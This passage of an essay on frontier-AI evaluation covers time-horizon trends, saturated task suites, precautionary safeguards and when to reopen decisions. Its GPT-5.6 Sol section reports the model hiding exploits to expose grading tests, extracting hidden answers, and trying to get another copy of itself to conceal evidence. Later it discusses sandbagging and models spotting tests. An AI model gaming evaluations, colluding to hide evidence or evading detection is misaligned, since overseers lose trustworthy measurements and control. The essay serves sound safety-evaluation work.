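Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both of AISI's trends by a wide margin. AISI could not say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its February estimate had looked fairly solid because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. This check shows whether a trend depends on a single past model, but not whether the next model will follow the trend.

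Evaluators can act before they know the answer. In either case, they should recalculate the required gain from the new score. If the jump was worth one doubling, three of the four doublings remain, which would take 14 months at the February rate. If the doubling time has also fallen to three months, they would take only nine. It seems sensible to plan for nine until evaluators can tell from several more models which estimate is right.

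### When models solve the longest tasks

Evaluators find a model's time horizon by looking for the task length at which it starts to fail, so they need tasks it fails. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and once AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. AISI can't use results like these to tell a 20-hour horizon from a 100-hour one.

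AISI knows that the limit understates what models can do, but keeps it because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. This is reasonable for comparing models over time, but a team deciding whether to stop eliciting should look at the results without the limit.

METR has the same problem with software. Its suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR has human completion times for only five of them. It estimated the rest, and about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 20 hours might therefore take anywhere from five to 80 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

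With so few long tasks, small decisions about the analysis greatly affect the estimated horizon. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's horizon under several of the alternatives that METR considered. The third and fourth horizons below the main estimate come from METR's general percentages for recent models, and the last column is simple arithmetic.

| Change to the analysis | Horizon | Doublings short of 20 hours |
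|---|---|---|
| None (after the March correction) | 12 hours | 0.7 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | 1.2 |
| Use only the private tasks | 7.2 hours | 1.5 |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | about 10.5 hours | 0.9 |
| Allow for errors in task lengths | about 8.4 hours, very uncertain | 1.3 |

Oddly, giving the model extra successes lowers its horizon. This happens because METR's curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. When a model does fail a few, the fitted curve flattens and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the horizon is shorter.

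These alternatives make the model look further from the threshold, but the same flat curve also understates its 80% horizon. Counting the short tasks as successes nearly doubles Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, to over two hours. In November 2025, METR cited GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's probable inability to reach two hours at 80% as a sign that it was too unreliable for sophisticated sabotage. These corrections are therefore less reassuring to an evaluator who worries about reliability than to one who looks only at the 50% horizon.

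One of the time-horizon paper's main authors thinks many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026). A model half a doubling below a threshold is effectively at the threshold.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different horizons from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one case it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

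| How METR treated the cheating | Horizon | Range | Position relative to 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.8 doublings below |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.8 doublings above |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | At least 3.8 doublings above |

Discarding the suspect runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the lowest figure, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

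Whether cheating counts as success has mattered more with each of the OpenAI models for which both figures are available. Counting it raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from about 2.7 hours to 3.8, or half a doubling. For GPT-5.4, Smith reports a rise from 5.7 to 13 hours, or 1.2 doublings. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference is more than four and a half doublings. The effect has grown partly because the newer models are closer to the end of the suite, where a few long tasks determine the result.

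Treating cheating as failure is fair if the question is whether a model can do honest software work. It is less clearly right if the danger is hacking, because finding a way into a hidden grading system is itself a hacking skill. Evaluators can also try to get better data by closing the loophole, stating the rules more clearly, and rerunning the tasks to see whether the model can solve them without cheating. METR believes that its prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so clearer rules could help.

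METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together led it to believe that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research.

METR had therefore used the trend to decide which of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were believable, whereas with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it had used the measured score to check that the trend was holding. Relying on the trend is reasonable when the measurement has failed, but it would miss a model that really had broken the trend, which is the case that matters most. The other benchmarks are the better safeguard against this, although METR's summary doesn't name them or give the scores. The verdict is more convincing because full automation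 of AI research is a demanding threshold. The same evidence would not have been enough to place the model below a less demanding threshold.

OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and had told METR about these incidents. This gave METR some further reassurance, as a sign that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

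### What evaluators can do

When the margin is thin, more elicitation is worth doing only if it could change the verdict. Another round of general prompt improvements across the whole suite probably won't. A team should pick the tasks closest to the threshold and the methods most likely to push the model over it, such as fine-tuning on the dangerous task or removing the token limit. This can take little effort. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, lifting the token limit settled the one long task that the model had not solved every time.

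Adding harder tasks helps when a model can already complete nearly all of the suite. METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which reduced the top of Opus 4.5's uncertainty range from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. That shrinks the allowance for measurement error in the stopping inequality from 2.1 doublings to 1.2, with no change to the model or its elicitation. But such tasks are expensive to build and time. If three people each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing it costs $12,000, and timing 20 tasks costs $240,000. Models may also outgrow the new tasks within months. AISI is building new simulated networks and adding active defences, which make tests harder without simply making them longer.

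Evaluators should widen the safety margin when the trend has become less reliable. By AISI's figures, the allowance for six months of progress rose from 0.75 doublings in November to 1.3 in February. But a wider margin adds no information about the model, and it helps only if the model is far enough below the threshold. If a model is only a third of a doubling below, any margin large enough to be useful will put it over.

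The developer's remaining option is to treat the threshold as crossed and apply the safeguards that a positive result would have triggered, without claiming that the model has the dangerous capability.

### Treating the threshold as crossed

Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the model knew more about these subjects than its predecessors, and Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the risk. It released the model with stronger protection against theft of the weights and filters aimed at weapons-related misuse. Anthropic explained that evaluations take longer as models approach a threshold, and that adopting the safeguards early made release simpler and gave it experience with them. It still had to show that the model fell short of the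 next level up, and concluded that the model did.

In July 2025, OpenAI chose to be cautious and treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. A company that has taken this step tends to repeat it for later models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, OpenAI reused the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.

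OpenAI took a similar position on hacking in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level. In September it designated the model Critical. A company that had waited for proof would have kept the model under weaker controls in the weeks between.

### What the caution costs

Safeguards block some legitimate work. A filter that blocks questions about making a pathogen more transmissible will also stop some vaccine researchers, and a hacking filter hinders people defending their own networks. Developers also have to build and maintain the filters, and tighter security slows down their staff.

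The cost depends mainly on what the threshold requires. Suppose, as before, that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be as bad as losing 200 weeks of work, and that the safeguards would prevent the harm completely. These figures are invented:

| What treating the model as dangerous involves | Cost | Worth it if the chance of a crossing is above |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing existing safeguards | 1 week | 0.5% |
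| Building new safeguards | 10 weeks | 5% |
| Withholding the model | 100 weeks | 50% |

This explains why companies can be quick to treat a new model as High in biology when they already have the safeguards, and why it is much harder to accept the same approach for a threshold that would keep a model off the market. In the second case, a few weeks of well-aimed elicitation are a short delay compared with withholding the model. But anyone who puts the harm from a miss at 2,000 weeks would withhold the model even at a 5% chance that it has crossed the threshold.

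Critics can also object that caution makes the threshold less informative. If developers treat every new model as dangerous, outsiders can't tell which ones are, and a company that has already switched on its safeguards has less reason to pay for tests to find out. Users may also lose patience with restrictions that nobody can justify with evidence, which would make restrictions harder to impose when the evidence is strong.

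These are good reasons to keep measuring after adopting the safeguards. They are much weaker reasons to clear the model, because the burden of precaution doesn't make an inconclusive test reassuring. Adopting safeguards as a precaution can also create false confidence if people forget that safeguards designed for one level may be inadequate for the next. Anthropic's practice of separately checking Opus 4 against the next level is the right one.

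### When to reopen the decision

A decision to stop is a finding about particular methods, budgets and uses at a particular time. Several kinds of news should prompt evaluators to look at it again:

- Someone publishes a scaffold that does much better on similar tasks. CORE-Bench showed that this can happen within days of a careful evaluation.
- A larger token budget becomes affordable, or a score turns out to have been rising when the budget ran out.
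- The developer updates the model without giving it a new name. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview that solved The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts. It also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, which no model had done before.
- The developer starts to sell fine-tuning or releases the weights, so the original finding no longer covers everyone who can modify the model.
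- Enough time passes to use up the allowance for progress.
- The evaluators correct their own measurements. The new suite lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 0.6 doublings, which would be enough to reverse a close decision.
- A condition behind the verdict stops being true. In 2025, METR relied on OpenAI's statements that it did not depend on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety work and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.
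- People get results from the model that its test scores did not predict.

The last of these has already affected part of METR's reasoning. METR had based its 20-hour bound partly on its early-2025 trial of experienced programmers, but by February 2026 its newer data suggested that recent models did speed them up materially. METR thought the true effect was probably larger than the data showed, because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Other evidence still supports the view that tests overstate practical ability. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

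Checks for sandbagging also go out of date. In November 2026, METR published a study of 19 alignment tests, which look at how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell them apart, often because a scenario looked fake. So honest-looking reasoning in an invented blackmail scenario is weaker evidence that the same model is trying its best on a hacking test. A team that relied on such scenarios should read the reasoning from the capability tests themselves.

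Evaluators can respond to some triggers without repeating the whole evaluation. They can start by running the new scaffold or model version on a few tasks near the threshold, and repeat the rest only if the results improve. A full round at METR usually involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because software breaks and people have to review suspected cheating.

Some frameworks require part of the list above, and the EU's code of practice comes closest to covering it. Its signatories commit to updating their report on a model when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power during use, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. Under the code, signatories should also generally update the reports on their most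 capable models at least every six months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys a model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. Anthropic's current policy relies mainly on its regular Risk Reports, while Google DeepMind says only that it may test more often if progress speeds up.

None of these rules sets how large an improvement by outsiders must be to require a new test, so developers must still judge whether a new scaffold is material. At AISI's February rate, models gain about 1.3 doublings during the six-month interval, so a developer that relies on the interval alone needs at least that much margin when it makes its decision.
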